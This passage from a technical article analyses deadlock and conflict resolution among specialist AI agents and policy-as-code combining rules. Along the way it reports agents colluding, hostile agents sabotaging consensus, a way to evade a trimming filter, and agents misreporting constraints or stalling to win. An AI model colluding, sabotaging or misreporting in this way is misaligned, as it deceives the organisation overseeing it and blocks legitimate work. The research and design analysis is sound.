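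*Mapping Human Anti-Collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists other remedies drawn from human institutions: sanctions, rewards for whistleblowers, auditing, market design and governance. Cahyono's results give little support to sanctions on their own. An unexplained penalty had no significant effect, but an explained one reliably reduced approvals in GPT-6-Luna and, less strongly, in DeepSeek. Erasing both agents' memory was far more effective, but in the payment service it would also erase legitimate agreements and the reasons for them. Before resetting the agents, the organisation would need to save the hard constraints and approved waivers in a separate record. It would also need to change the rule or reward that had started the approvals, or the reset agents could start them again.

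## Deadlock

Honest agents with an accurate record and no private channel may still fail to agree on a configuration. Such a deadlock has three possible causes, and each needs a different remedy. From outside, the deadlocks look much the same, because in each case the agents exchange messages until time runs out.

| Cause | Example in the payment service | What would end the deadlock |
|---|---|---|
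| No feasible configuration exists | The budget is too small for what Security and Networking require. | Somebody with authority changes a constraint. |
| One exists, but the agents don't find or accept it | Security holds out for dedicated inspection. | A better search, or a reason to settle |
| The procedure fails | Cost accepts the deal in a message that the software cannot read. | A repaired message or a restart |

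*Toward an Unbiased Collective Memory for Efficient LLM-Based Agentic 6G Cross-Domain Management* (Chergui, Catalan Cid and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes similar kinds of failure in a simulated mobile network. One agent controls the radio bandwidth and tries to save energy. The other controls the processor speed of a nearby server and tries to keep delays short. They have eight rounds to agree on both values, and the delay must stay below 10 milliseconds. The talks can fail because an agent declares that no agreement is possible, the rounds run out, or a message does not fit the required format.

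With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9 of 50 negotiations went unresolved when the agents had no memory of earlier ones, compared with 7 when they had an ordinary memory and 2 when their memory deliberately included past failures. The difference between the two kinds of memory could be due to chance. A later version of the study replaced the language model with a fixed decision rule. In that version, 2.0% of negotiations in groups of two to eight agents went unresolved, and there were no unreadable messages because the software allowed only output in the required format. Neither version breaks down the unresolved negotiations by cause.

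One of the transcripts shows why a declared impasse is weak evidence that no deal exists. The radio agent varied only the bandwidth, testing 20 and 25 megahertz at the same processor speed in a network simulation, which predicted a delay of 10.87 milliseconds both times. The software then announced on the agent's behalf that no agreement was possible. In the next round, the other agent proposed a faster processor, and in the third round the two settled on a configuration with a delay of about 7 milliseconds.

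An organisation can identify the cause of a deadlock more reliably by checking the message log for procedural errors and then giving the agents' stated constraints to a solver. If there are no such errors and the solver finds a feasible configuration, the agents missed or refused it, as they did in many of the scored voting games.

### A conflict that no two agents have

Suppose the organisation cuts the payment service's budget from $9,000 to $8,000 a month. The only feasible configuration costs $8,500, so none remains. Yet any two of the agents could still reach a deal without the third:

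| Agents | Configurations that meet both agents' hard constraints |
|---|---|
| Security and Networking | Two regions, private access, and shared ($8,500) or dedicated inspection ($10,000) |
| Security and Cost | One region, private access, and shared ($5,500) or dedicated inspection ($7,000) |
| Networking and Cost | Two regions with public access and no inspection ($7,000), public access and shared inspection ($7,500), or private access and no inspection ($8,000) |

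This kind of deadlock is easy to misread because, to any two agents, the third seems to be the only obstacle to a deal. Cost and Networking can blame Security, for example, while Security and Cost can blame Networking. The agents may keep negotiating without progress, or the one that concedes most readily may drop a hard constraint.

Four requirements conflict: private access, some inspection, latency of at most 40 milliseconds and a bill of at most $8,000. They form a minimal unsatisfiable set, another name for the minimal conflict set described earlier.

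Three or more requirements can conflict even when every pair of them is compatible, and checking requirements in pairs cannot reveal such a conflict. The QUARE system classifies conflicts between two requirements at a time, so it could miss one of this kind. Checking larger groups one by one quickly becomes impractical. Ten requirements form 45 pairs, 120 groups of three and 210 groups of four.

A constraint solver avoids this by testing all the requirements together. If they are infeasible, it can isolate a minimal conflict by leaving out one requirement at a time. Suppose the list also contains a harmless fifth requirement, that inspection must add no more than 10 milliseconds. The solver then proceeds as follows:

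1. It leaves out the limit on inspection delay. The other four are still infeasible, so this requirement is not needed for the conflict, and the solver discards it.
2. It leaves out private access. Two regions with public access and shared inspection now work, so private access is part of the conflict, and the solver puts it back.
3. It leaves out inspection. Two regions with private access and no inspection work at exactly $8,000, so this requirement goes back too.
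4. It leaves out the latency limit. One region with private access and shared inspection works, so the limit goes back.
5. It leaves out the budget. The old $8,500 configuration works, so the budget goes back.

Five tests are enough for five requirements. If a list contains several conflicts, this method finds one, and the order of the tests determines which. After somebody resolves that conflict, the solver has to run again.

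The solver can also work out how far each requirement would have to move, which is more useful to the person who must decide:

| Smallest change | Configuration it allows |
|---|---|
| Raise the budget by $500 | Two regions, private access, shared inspection |
| Raise the latency limit from 40 to 50 milliseconds | One region, private access, dedicated inspection, at $7,000 |
| Allow public access | Two regions, public access, shared inspection, at $7,500 |
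| Allow the service to run without inspection | Two regions, private access, no inspection, at $8,000 |

The agents would not find a fifth option among the twelve configurations by arguing longer, so they need someone who can grant one of these four changes.

### Failing to agree when nothing is at stake

In the opposite case, every option is acceptable to every agent. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, had groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents try to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a random number and had no reason to prefer it to anyone else's. In each round, the agents proposed a number with a short justification, saw the others' proposals and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents succeeded if they all held the same number and it was one of the starting numbers.

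Only 41.6% of 600 games succeeded, even though none contained a hostile agent. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its games and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Across both models, success fell from 46.6% with 4 agents to 33.3% with 16. Most failed games ran out of rounds, although a valid agreement was available in every game.

Warning the agents that saboteurs might be present also lowered the success rate. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 75.4% of games without the warning and 59.1% with it. Suspicion alone may therefore make it harder for agents to agree. Real saboteurs lowered the success rate further, mostly by preventing agreement rather than by steering the group to a wrong number.

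Larger groups have a harder task because a single mismatched agent makes the whole group fail. If each agent independently chose the common number 95% of the time, all of them would match in 81% of games with 4 agents but only 44% with 16. This may partly explain why the robots described earlier did so much better, since most of them had to agree with just one other.

Both models are small and come from the same family, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest current models. But the task was far easier than a real negotiation. With a shared rule, such as taking the lowest starting number, the agents could have solved it in the second round, after seeing one another's first proposals. They were given no such rule and often failed to settle on one themselves.

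### Discarding the highest and lowest numbers

Computer scientists have studied agreement among unreliable machines since the 1980s, and some of their methods also help language models. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) gave a similar number game to 15 honest copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, and some hostile copies that tried to split the group by proposing very high or very low numbers. By an established theorem, some procedure can guarantee agreement if the total number of agents is at least 3*B* + 1, where *B* is the number of hostile ones. That allows for up to seven hostile agents alongside 15 honest ones, but the language models often failed to reach agreement when there were only two.

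Anand and Pappas then put a filter between the messages and each honest agent. Suppose there are seven agents, two of them hostile. One round works like this:

1. The filter collects the proposals: 22, 1, 24, 20, 49, 23 and 22. The hostile agents proposed 1 and 49.
2. It sorts them: 1, 20, 22, 22, 23, 24, 49.
3. It removes the two lowest and the two highest, because there may be two hostile agents. This leaves 22, 22 and 23.
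4. The honest agent sees only these three numbers and makes its next proposal.

The filter discards two honest proposals, 20 and 24, but this does no harm when any number is acceptable. A hostile proposal can survive only if it has two proposals below it and two above it. Since there is only one other hostile agent, at least one proposal on each side must be honest, so any hostile proposal that survives lies within the range of the honest ones.

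The method does not require knowing exactly how many agents are hostile. In one test, the filter always removed six numbers from each end:

| Hostile agents | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten games, but the pattern was similar in the other tests in which every agent received every other agent's number. In a network where some agents could not hear from some of the others, the filter added little because agreement was already common without it. The filter helped even when there were no hostile agents to exclude (first row of the table), apparently because it left the honest agents with only a few similar numbers to choose from. Without the filter, groups with six hostile agents never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

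The hostile agents were easy to catch because they proposed extreme values, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas point out that a cleverer agent could get past the filter by proposing numbers inside the honest range.

### Why a configuration is harder to agree on

Numbers have an order, so a filter can identify the extreme ones, and in these games the middle was always acceptable. Configurations have no such order or middle. Public access isn't meaningfully higher or lower than private access, and a mixture of several acceptable configurations may be unacceptable.

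Suppose the payment service's agents applied the filter to each setting separately, removing one vote from each end. If each agent votes for its ideal value, the one remaining vote on each setting is the majority's choice. The filter therefore discards Security's requirement for private access, just as it would discard a saboteur's proposal. It returns one region, public access and no inspection, the same infeasible result as the earlier majority vote.

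Anand and Pappas name plans and structured decisions as the next problem. The difficulty is more basic than the filter. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* that classical consensus procedures place no constraint on the quality of the value that the machines agree on. These procedures were designed to make computers hold the same record, and any proposed record would do, but specialist agents need to agree on one of the few configurations, if any, that meet everybody's requirements.

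### Mediators and optimisers that supply deals

A mediator can propose a deal that none of the parties would have offered, and an optimiser can calculate which deals are worth proposing. *MAESTRO*, by Chatzistefanidis, Leone and Nikaein, combined the two for companies that share a mobile base station. The companies' agents, which ran on GPT-4o, had to agree on one data rate. Without the optimiser, the result differed from the calculated optimum by an average of 8 megabits per second (Mbps). The result was closer when the mediator received the optimiser's answer as a suggestion, and matched the optimum when the mediator received it as a firm instruction.

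The researchers still recommend treating the optimiser's output as advice, because it may only approximate the best deal and the language model may take into account something in a company's written request that the formula leaves out. This is reasonable for preferences, but the mediator should not have the same freedom to interpret a hard constraint.

*MAESTRO* also tests negotiation without a mediator, using agents with different personalities. One agent's goal was a low rate to save money, and the other's was a high rate for quality. Two normal agents settled at about 55 Mbps, while two hostile agents did not collaborate. When a hostile quality agent faced an easily swayed cost agent, the result was 100 Mbps, which fully met the quality agent's goal. Telling specialists to be tough can therefore produce either deadlock or a one-sided agreement, depending on the other agent.

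*Symbiotic Agents* (Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein, 2025) gave every negotiator help from the optimiser. Before the talks, the optimiser ran 100 quick calculations from slightly different starting demands and used the results to set a range that probably contained the best data rate. Each agent then had to stay within this range or explain why it had not.

| Model | Error without the range | Error with the range | Rounds without the range | Rounds with the range |
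|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.0 Mbps | 0.6 Mbps | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3 Mbps | 0.7 Mbps | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.0 Mbps | 1.2 Mbps | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.5 Mbps | 1.3 Mbps | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The benefit held in groups of 2 to 20 agents. The median error stayed below 1.3 Mbps with the range but grew to between 10 and 22 Mbps without it as more agents joined.

These figures measure how good the agreements were, not how often the agents deadlocked, and three of the four models took as many rounds as before. The range was also an estimate of the value the researchers scored the agents against, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. A well-tuned optimiser working alone had an error of 0.9 Mbps and took almost no time. For this task, the language models added little accuracy, although they could explain the result. The optimiser needs careful tuning, however,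 because a badly tuned one missed by 22 Mbps, more than any of the language models did on their own.

The optimiser's formula also treats every demand as a preference. If a company wants *d* and gets *x*, its score is −α(*x* − *d*)², where α is how much it minds the difference. In one example, two companies asked for 10 and 90 Mbps and the group settled on 54. If the second company had needed at least 60 to run its service, the formula would have applied a modest penalty to 54 instead of ruling it out.

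### Three offers that were already feasible

Agoran (Chatzistefanidis, Nikaein and colleagues, 2025), a later system for sharing a mobile network, does enforce hard limits. An optimiser generates many ways of dividing the network's resources, scales down any that exceed the total budgets, and discards any that break a customer's own limits. Of the rest, it keeps only those that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other option is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. It sends three of these to the agents, each agent picks a favourite and gives a reason, and a mediator recommends one.

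The researchers tested this on a working 5G base station with three customers: an airport lounge that streamed video, a factory that controlled robots and a network of cheap sensors. The test had four phases with different signal conditions and demands. The agents agreed after one round in every phase, and every agreement met all the customers' limits.

Removing infeasible deals before the talks begin is probably the most useful idea in these systems, because the agents then cannot agree on an invalid one. But the test shows less about deadlock than its perfect record suggests, because the agents had little to disagree about in the first phase. The three offers were nearly identical: the lounge would get 60.7, 60.0 or 60.1 Mbps, and the factory's delay would be 1.49 or 1.48 milliseconds. The offers differed mainly in energy use, and the agents chose the one that used the least, which the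 mediator had been instructed to prefer.

In the second phase, the signal became much weaker, and the three agreed rates added up to only 25 Mbps. The network could hardly have met the customers' minimum rates from the first phase, which totalled 85 Mbps. But the customers restated their requirements at the start of each phase, and this time their minimums totalled 17 Mbps. This change in the constraints prevented the deadlock before the optimiser did anything. The equivalent step in the payment service is finding another $500.

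Agoran's mediator also has some power over agents that resist. When software warned hostile agents about their behaviour, their final proposals were about 20% closer to the group's consensus than those of unwarned hostile agents. A separate trust score falls slightly, by at most 5% of the full score, when an agent's choice differs from the mediator's recommendation. An organisation shouldn't copy this feature for specialists with vetoes, because Security would lose trust whenever it rejected a recommended configuration that broke its rule.

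### Round limits and escalation

Every practical system needs a limit on rounds, but stopping the talks does not resolve the disagreement. Ruan and colleagues found that groups of reasoning models took an average of 2.0 rounds to converge on school arithmetic problems and 4.1 on competition mathematics, so any fixed limit will be too long for some problems and too short for others. They also note that a majority in one round can disappear in the next. In their example, two of three agents first answer 17, then one of them corrects its mistake and the majority answer becomes 13.

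Their own system ends the discussion once enough agents have held the same answer for long enough, and cancels the work of any that are still thinking. On four sets of test problems, it finished 1.2 to 20 times faster than other methods, with accuracy within 2.5%. This suits agents that are all answering one question, but a group with vetoes has to wait for every agent that holds one. In the payment service, the slowest agent might be Security, still searching its handbook for a rule that forbids the deal.

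A deadline also encourages concessions. Chergui and colleagues told their agents to accept less favourable compromises in the last two rounds. This can end a stalemate over preferences, such as Security's wish for dedicated inspection. With an $8,000 budget, however, the agents could end the talks only by giving up a hard constraint, so the same instruction would produce an invalid agreement.

When the limit is reached, the software should therefore first find out why the agents have not agreed. If a message was unreadable, the software can resend or repair it. If the solver finds a feasible configuration, the software can propose it to the agents. If none exists, the software should refer the matter to a person, because only someone with authority can change a hard constraint.

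That person needs a short summary of the possible fixes as well as the transcript. The four smallest changes in the earlier table fit on one page, and each has an obvious owner. Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein mention a system that does something similar for optimisation problems. It describes an infeasible problem in ordinary language, identifies the likely sources of the conflict and suggests changes. Without such a summary, the person may side with the agent that argued best, or overrule whichever one seems to be blocking a deal. Escalating every disagreement would remove the agents' reason to settle anything themselves, so they should normally resolve disagreements about preferences.

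### Fallback configurations and bargaining power

An organisation can also choose in advance a fallback configuration that takes effect automatically if the agents fail to agree. This prevents the worst consequence of deadlock, which is having no working service, but it also changes the negotiation, because each agent will reject any proposal it considers worse for itself than the fallback.

Suppose the budget is $10,000. Two configurations are now feasible, both with two regions and private access. Cost prefers the one with shared inspection at $8,500, and Security prefers the one with dedicated inspection at $10,000. If the fallback is shared inspection, Cost can get its preferred configuration by rejecting every other proposal and waiting, even without a good argument. Security can do the same if the fallback is dedicated inspection.

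The Nash bargaining solution, which Chergui and colleagues use as a yardstick for their agents' deals, expresses this in numbers. It is the deal that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are what the two sides get from the deal and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are what they get without one. Suppose they are dividing 100 points. If both get nothing without a deal, the solution is 50 points each. If the first side would get 30 points from the fallback, the solution gives it 65 and leaves 35 for the other. It gains 15 points without having to use the fallback.

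When the agents fail to agree, the existing system often stays in place, which can favour one agent even though nobody chose that. Suppose the payment service currently runs in one region with public access and no inspection. It costs $4,000 a month, which suits Cost perfectly, but it breaks the other two agents' hard constraints. Cost then gains from every week of delay. Like the covert blocker in the voting games, it prefers failure to any possible deal, although it need not be dishonest.

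A fallback should therefore meet every hard constraint, or else a deadlock will put an invalid configuration into service. With the $8,000 budget, none of the twelve configurations qualifies, and the only safe fallback is not to launch the service. Access-control software often follows a similar rule and denies any request that no policy has approved. Even this fallback isn't neutral, because an agent that would rather not launch can get its way by rejecting every proposal. An organisation can limit that agent's advantage by making the fallback temporary and sending the dispute to a person when the fallback expires.

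### When a solver can replace the negotiation

A solver is the better choice when somebody has written down every hard constraint in a form software can check, the figures are correct, and the organisation has decided how to choose among feasible configurations. The result then does not depend on which agent is most persuasive.

A solver that checks every possibility can also show that no solution exists. An optimiser such as Agoran's, which improves a random sample of options over many generations, cannot show this, because a feasible option may exist among those it never tried.

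But either program works only with what it receives. A solver would have missed Security's unlisted rule about other services on shared inspection equipment and correctly reported that the configuration met every listed constraint. Someone still has to ask each specialist about unlisted rules.

False entries are just as damaging. If Networking entered its false latency figure from the collusion example, the solver would correctly conclude that no configuration meets the stated constraints, even with the original budget. Agents that know a solver decides also have a reason to exaggerate, so Security might enter its wish for dedicated inspection as a hard constraint. As in a negotiation, the safeguards are measured latencies and a written source for every hard constraint.

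The solver also works only with the options and limits it is given. It cannot propose moving the old marketing website to other equipment, because that option is not in the table, and it cannot determine whether users could tolerate 50 milliseconds. Discussion among specialists is most useful for these questions, since each has information about why its own constraint exists and how far that constraint could be relaxed. Once they agree on a new option or obtain a new limit, the solver can search again.

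## Rules for combining verdicts in policy-as-code

Many organisations already run policy-as-code software, which is simpler than a solver and only checks configurations that somebody has proposed. Each department writes its rules, or policies, as short programs, and the software applies them to every request or proposed configuration before anything changes. Each policy returns a verdict, such as permit or deny. Verdicts from different departments can conflict, so the software also needs a fixed combining rule to turn them into one decision.

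The older approach is to write permission checks into the application itself. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes the drawbacks of this approach. Programmers easily get such checks wrong, for example by dropping a "not". Auditors have to read the application's code to find out who may do what, and every policy change means changing that code.

Policies written as programs also suit specialist agents, because a policy's verdict doesn't depend on how many agents disagree with it. Security's policy denies public access even if every other agent argues for it. The combining rule determines whether that denial overrides the other policies' verdicts.

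### Four rules from the XACML standard

The best-known combining rules come from XACML, a standard language for access-control policies published by OASIS, a standards body. Its four main rules are:

- **Deny-overrides:** if any policy denies, the result is deny.
- **Permit-overrides:** if any policy permits, the result is permit.
- **First-applicable:** the software goes through the policies in order, and the first one that applies decides.
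- **Only-one-applicable:** if exactly one policy applies, its verdict is the result. If more than one applies, the software returns "indeterminate" instead of choosing between them.

In the payment service, let each agent's policy permit every configuration that meets its hard constraint and deny the rest. The rules then give very different results for the same twelve configurations:

| Combining rule | Configurations that pass |
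|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | 1 |
| Permit-overrides | 12 |
| First-applicable, Cost first | 11 |
| First-applicable, Networking first | 6 |
| First-applicable, Security first | 4 |
| Only-one-applicable | All 12 are indeterminate |

Deny-overrides passes only the feasible configuration, because at least one agent denies each of the others for breaking a constraint. Permit-overrides passes all twelve, because at least one agent permits each of them. Cost permits the eleven within budget, and Security and Networking both permit the twelfth, which costs $10,000.

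Under first-applicable, Cost's policy applies to every configuration, so it decides every case and the software never evaluates the other two. Open Policy Agent's *Orderly versus Disorderly Policies* points out that when two authors combine ordered policies, the author whose policy comes first wins every conflict. The software doesn't report these conflicts, so the authors need extra tools to find where they disagree.

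Only-one-applicable fails here because all three policies apply to every configuration. It suits an organisation whose policies are meant to cover separate resources, so an overlap is a mistake that needs fixing.

The names of two other XACML rules are easy to misread. Axiomatics' *Combining algorithms*, a guide to a commercial product, explains that deny-unless-permit returns permit if any policy permits, and deny otherwise. This rule would pass all twelve configurations, although its name sounds strict. The more lenient-sounding permit-unless-deny would pass only the feasible configuration, as long as every policy is working.

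### Missing policies and errors

A policy returns "not applicable" when the request falls outside what it covers. It returns "indeterminate" when the software cannot work out a verdict, for instance because information is missing. Either result can change which configurations pass.

If Security's policy covers services labelled "production" but the proposal labels the payment service "prod", the policy no longer applies, and deny-overrides combines only the other two verdicts. Five configurations now pass, and four of them break Security's constraint.

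The usual precaution, denying any request that no policy permits, doesn't help here because Cost and Networking permit those five configurations. OASIS warns of a related danger in systems that treat "not applicable" as permission, as many web servers do. The same web address can be written in several ways, and if a policy doesn't recognise one of them, the server lets the request through.

If the proposal arrives without its monthly bill, and Cost's policy marks the bill as required, Cost's verdict is indeterminate. Deny-overrides still rejects the ten configurations that Security or Networking denies. The other two, with shared and dedicated inspection, become indeterminate. Whether they pass depends on the program that carries out the decision, which XACML calls the policy enforcement point. A deny-biased enforcement point refuses anything without an explicit permit, so neither passes.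 A permit-biased one allows anything without an explicit denial, so both pass, including the one that costs $10,000. XACML also defines a basic enforcement point, but leaves its behaviour in this case undefined.

### Consensus, majority and conflict

Researchers at Purdue University and IBM found XACML's four rules too limited. Li, Wang and colleagues (2008), in *A Formal Language for Specifying Policy Combining Algorithms in Access Control*, add a separate verdict, "conflict", for disagreements that a rule leaves for somebody else to settle. They also describe several further rules:

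- **Weak consensus** permits a request if at least one policy permits it and none denies it. It denies a request if at least one denies it and none permits it. If some permit and others deny, it returns conflict.
- **Strong consensus** permits or denies a request only if every policy returns that verdict. Otherwise it returns conflict.
- **Weak majority** follows whichever of permit and deny has more votes.

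Both consensus rules permit the payment service's one feasible configuration and return conflict for the other eleven. They deny nothing, because no configuration breaks all three agents' constraints. Weak majority permits eight configurations, the same eight that a two-of-three vote would permit.

The two consensus rules differ when a policy doesn't apply. If the wrong label stops Security's policy from applying, weak consensus permits the same five configurations as deny-overrides. Strong consensus permits none, because it requires a verdict from Security. Strong consensus is safer when every specialist's constraints are mandatory, but it also lets a department with no interest in a request block it.

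Li and colleagues define a rule with a small table that gives the result for each possible pair of verdicts. The software combines the first two verdicts, then combines the result with the third, and so on. Such a table cannot express a majority rule, which requires counting votes, so Li and colleagues add a memory to keep the count.

These rules handle an error by considering every verdict the failed policy could have returned. Suppose Cost's policy fails and could have returned either permit or deny. Under deny-overrides, if Security denies, the result is deny in both cases, so the error doesn't change it. If Security and Networking both permit, the result is uncertain because it depends on Cost's missing verdict.

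This method exposed a flaw in version 2.0 of XACML. In one example, a rule that could have permitted a request returns an error, the only rule that could have denied it doesn't apply, and a separate policy permits it. The request should be permitted whatever the failed rule would have returned, but version 2.0 denied it. The published version 3.0 distinguishes errors that could have hidden a denial from those that could have hidden only a permit, and its deny-overrides rule would permit the request.

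### Cedar, Cerbos and Open Policy Agent

Current systems resolve conflicts in different ways, so the same three constraints can protect the payment service in one system and fail in another.

Cedar is a policy language that AWS developed and uses in its own products. According to Cedar's security guide, a request passes only if at least one "permit" policy matches it and no "forbid" policy does. The order of the policies makes no difference. Security's constraint could look like this:

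```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"deploy", resource)
unless { context.access == "private" && context.inspection != "none" };
```

The policy blocks any deployment unless access is private and there is some form of inspection. If each agent writes only permit policies for the configurations it accepts, all twelve configurations pass, because any one permit is enough. The agents must therefore write hard constraints as forbid policies.

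Cedar also ignores any policy that causes an error, including a forbid policy. If a policy forbids deployment unless the bill is at most $9,000, a missing bill causes an error, so Cedar ignores the policy and the $10,000 configuration can pass. Cedar's validator, a program that checks policies against a description of the data, can warn that the bill might be missing. But a policy that forbids deployment when the bill is present and above $9,000 satisfies the validator and still does nothing if the bill is missing. The policy should instead forbid deployment unless the bill is present and at most $9,000.

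Cerbos, another authorisation system, also denies by default, but it resolves conflicts by role. If one role has both an allow and a deny, the deny takes precedence. If a user has several roles, an allow from any one of them is enough, provided that the same role has no deny. This prevents a second, less privileged role from locking out an administrator, but it would be a poor way to combine specialists' constraints. If the deploying agent had a security role, a networking role and a cost role, each with its own policy, all twelve configurations would pass. The organisation could avoid this by giving the agent a single role with all three sets of denials.

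Open Policy Agent lets policy writers choose how to combine verdicts. In Rego, its policy language, "allow" and "deny" are ordinary names with no built-in priority. Open Policy Agent's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a case much like the payment service, in which the compute, network and storage teams each write a policy and a cloud team writes another that allows a request only if all three teams allow it. With the same arrangement for Security, Networking and Cost, only the feasible configuration passes, and nothing passes if one policy is missing or fails.

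| Arrangement | All policies work | Security's policy doesn't apply | Cost's policy fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides, deny-biased enforcement | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Deny-overrides, permit-biased enforcement | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Cedar, with permits and forbids | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Open Policy Agent, all three must allow | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The four arrangements give the same result only while everything works. The last is the safest for hard constraints, but a fault in any department's policy stops every deployment. It also lets the cloud team remove a department's veto by deleting one line from the combined policy. None of the specialist agents should be able to edit that policy.

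Open Policy Agent policies can also return values instead of verdicts. If one rule sets inspection to "dedicated" and another sets it to "none", the software stops with an error, as Styra's *complete rules must not produce multiple outputs* explains. The error at least reveals the disagreement, which silently choosing one value would hide.

Policy-as-code systems mostly control what people and programs may do, but they can also check an AI agent's actions. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains how these policies work in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running agents. A policy there can refer to the parameters an agent passes to a tool, so it could check the number of regions in a deployment command before the command runs.

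### What Cedar's analysis can prove before deployment

Testing a policy on a few requests can miss a request it handles incorrectly. Cedar can check every possible request by translating policies into logical formulas and giving them to a solver. To compare two sets of policies, for example, the solver looks for a request that one set allows and the other refuses. Cedar shows the policy author any such request, and if none exists, the two sets are equivalent.

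Cutler and colleagues demonstrate this with an application for to-do lists. One policy lets every user create lists and see the lists they own, and another forbids interns from creating lists. A developer replaces both with a single policy that excludes interns. The solver finds an intern who could see his own lists under the old policies but not under the new one, which excludes interns from both actions. Limiting the exclusion to creating lists fixes the mistake. Translating and answering such questions took 75.1 milliseconds on average across the applications the researchers tested.

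The same analysis could prove that no request for public access to the payment service will pass, or that a tidier version of Security's policy has the same effect as the old one. Somebody could check this by hand for twelve configurations, but dozens of settings would produce too many combinations.

AWS also reports proofs that Cedar itself denies by default, that a forbid policy overrides any permit, and that the order of the policies has no effect. The developers proved these properties for a mathematical model of Cedar, then ran many random tests to check that the working program matches the model.

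These proofs cover only the policies someone has written and the data the software receives. Like a solver, they cannot reveal an unlisted rule or a false latency figure.

### Vetoes without proposals

A combining rule evaluates proposed configurations but doesn't generate them. If there are twelve possible configurations, and the agents submit ten and deny-overrides rejects all ten, the agents still don't know whether either of the other two would pass. A solver or the agents themselves must find a feasible configuration.

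Deny-overrides also gives every department with a policy a veto, whether or not it needs one. If Security encodes its wish for dedicated inspection as a requirement, the software rejects all twelve configurations. In a discussion, the other agents could at least have asked why Security insisted on it. Each new specialist adds to the problem, because once the existing policies cover every configuration, another policy can only remove options, and the payment service has only one option left.

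An organisation can narrow these vetoes. Open Policy Agent suggests that a combined policy could consult the compute team only about the computing parts of a request. In the payment service, the policy could consult Security only about access and inspection, so that Security could not block a second region merely because one region is easier to defend. Security could still demand dedicated equipment for inspection, so somebody would have to check any such demand against a written rule.

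### Exceptions, owners and expiry dates

Even a genuine hard constraint may need an exception. For example, the head of security might allow public access to the payment service for one month. Where the exception goes in the policies matters as much as what it allows.

With ordered policies, an author can put an exception at the top without knowing what the other policies contain, which is why Open Policy Agent recommends them for temporary overrides. This is convenient for an emergency ban but risky for a permission. If the top policy allows public access to the payment service and deny-overrides handles everything else, seven configurations pass. Four of them have no inspection, are too slow, or both, although nobody waived those requirements. An exception for a particular user in Cerbos has the same weakness, because an explicit allow in that user's own policy is final and Cerbos never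 checks the general policy for that action.

The exception is safer inside Security's own policy, which would then require inspection and either private access or a valid waiver. The other two policies still apply. Three configurations pass: the original one and two that use two regions with public access, one with shared inspection at $7,500 and one with dedicated inspection at $9,000. Cedar effectively requires this approach, since no new permit can override an existing forbid. A temporary ban takes one new policy, but a temporary permission requires editing the policy that denies it, which seems appropriate for hard constraints.

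Axiomatics offers a combining rule, on-permit-apply-second, that could also handle this. The first policy checks for a valid waiver. If it permits, the second policy decides, using the relaxed constraint. Otherwise, the third policy decides, using the ordinary constraint. The ordinary constraint also applies if the waiver check produces an error, so a fault in the check cannot create an exception.

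A combining rule receives only verdicts, so the organisation has to record separately who owns an exception and when it ends. The owner should be whoever has the authority to waive the constraint, rather than the agent that benefits from the waiver. XACML requires software to supply the current date and time, so a policy can automatically reject a waiver that has expired. But the check runs only when somebody makes a request. If the payment service is already public when the waiver expires, it stays public until the organisation checks it again.

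Exceptions can also grow without anybody editing them. OASIS describes a policy that lets everyone in an engineering department change source code except secretaries. The department merges with another whose secretaries are called "administrative assistants", so the exclusion doesn't cover them and they can change source code. OASIS adds that this is easy to avoid when one person manages all the policies, but needs explicit safeguards when several people do. Cedar's guide describes a similar problem with reused usernames. If a user called Alice leaves and a new Alice gets the same username, the new Alice inherits any permissions that nobody removed. The same could happen if an organisation replaced its deploying agent and reused the old one's name, so a waiver should refer to an identifier that will never be reused.

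### MACOG: security and cost agents that take turns

Agents can use policy checks while they are still designing a configuration. Khan, Wasif and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code*, built such a system, called MACOG. A user describes the cloud infrastructure they need, and eight agents turn the description into a program for Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud services from written instructions. The work proceeds in a fixed order:

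1. The Architect drafts a plan, and the Provider Harmonizer fits it to the cloud provider's current options.
2. The Engineer turns the plan into code. Software restricts its output to valid Terraform.
3. The Reviewer checks the code for mistakes.
4. The Security Prover runs security policies written for Open Policy Agent, along with other scanners.
5. The Cost and Capacity Planner calculates the price from a fixed catalogue and checks that the equipment is available.
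6. The DevOps agent tries out the deployment in a test environment.

The eighth agent, the Memory Curator, stores successful plans for the others to reuse. If a check fails, the system turns the error into a small edit and reruns the checks.

The agents take turns and do not negotiate. The Security Prover and the Cost and Capacity Planner are mostly wrappers around fixed tools and report what those tools find. Neither makes offers, trades away a preference, or tries to persuade the other. This avoids some of the failures of discussion, but it also means the agents cannot discover that a requirement was really a preference.

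MACOG accepts a program only if it passes every check, which works like deny-overrides. The system does calculate a weighted sum of the failures:

J = λ₁(1 − v_schema) + λ₂(1 − v_policy) + λ₃ max(0, cost − B) + λ₄(1 − v_deploy)

Each *v* is 1 if the program passes that check and 0 if it fails, *B* is the budget, and the λs are weights. Doing better than required does not lower *J*, unlike in the weighted sums where a low price can make up for a security failure. For example, spending $2,000 less than the budget leaves the cost term at zero. With positive weights, *J* reaches zero only when every check passes, so the weights affect which failure the system repairs first but not what it finally accepts.

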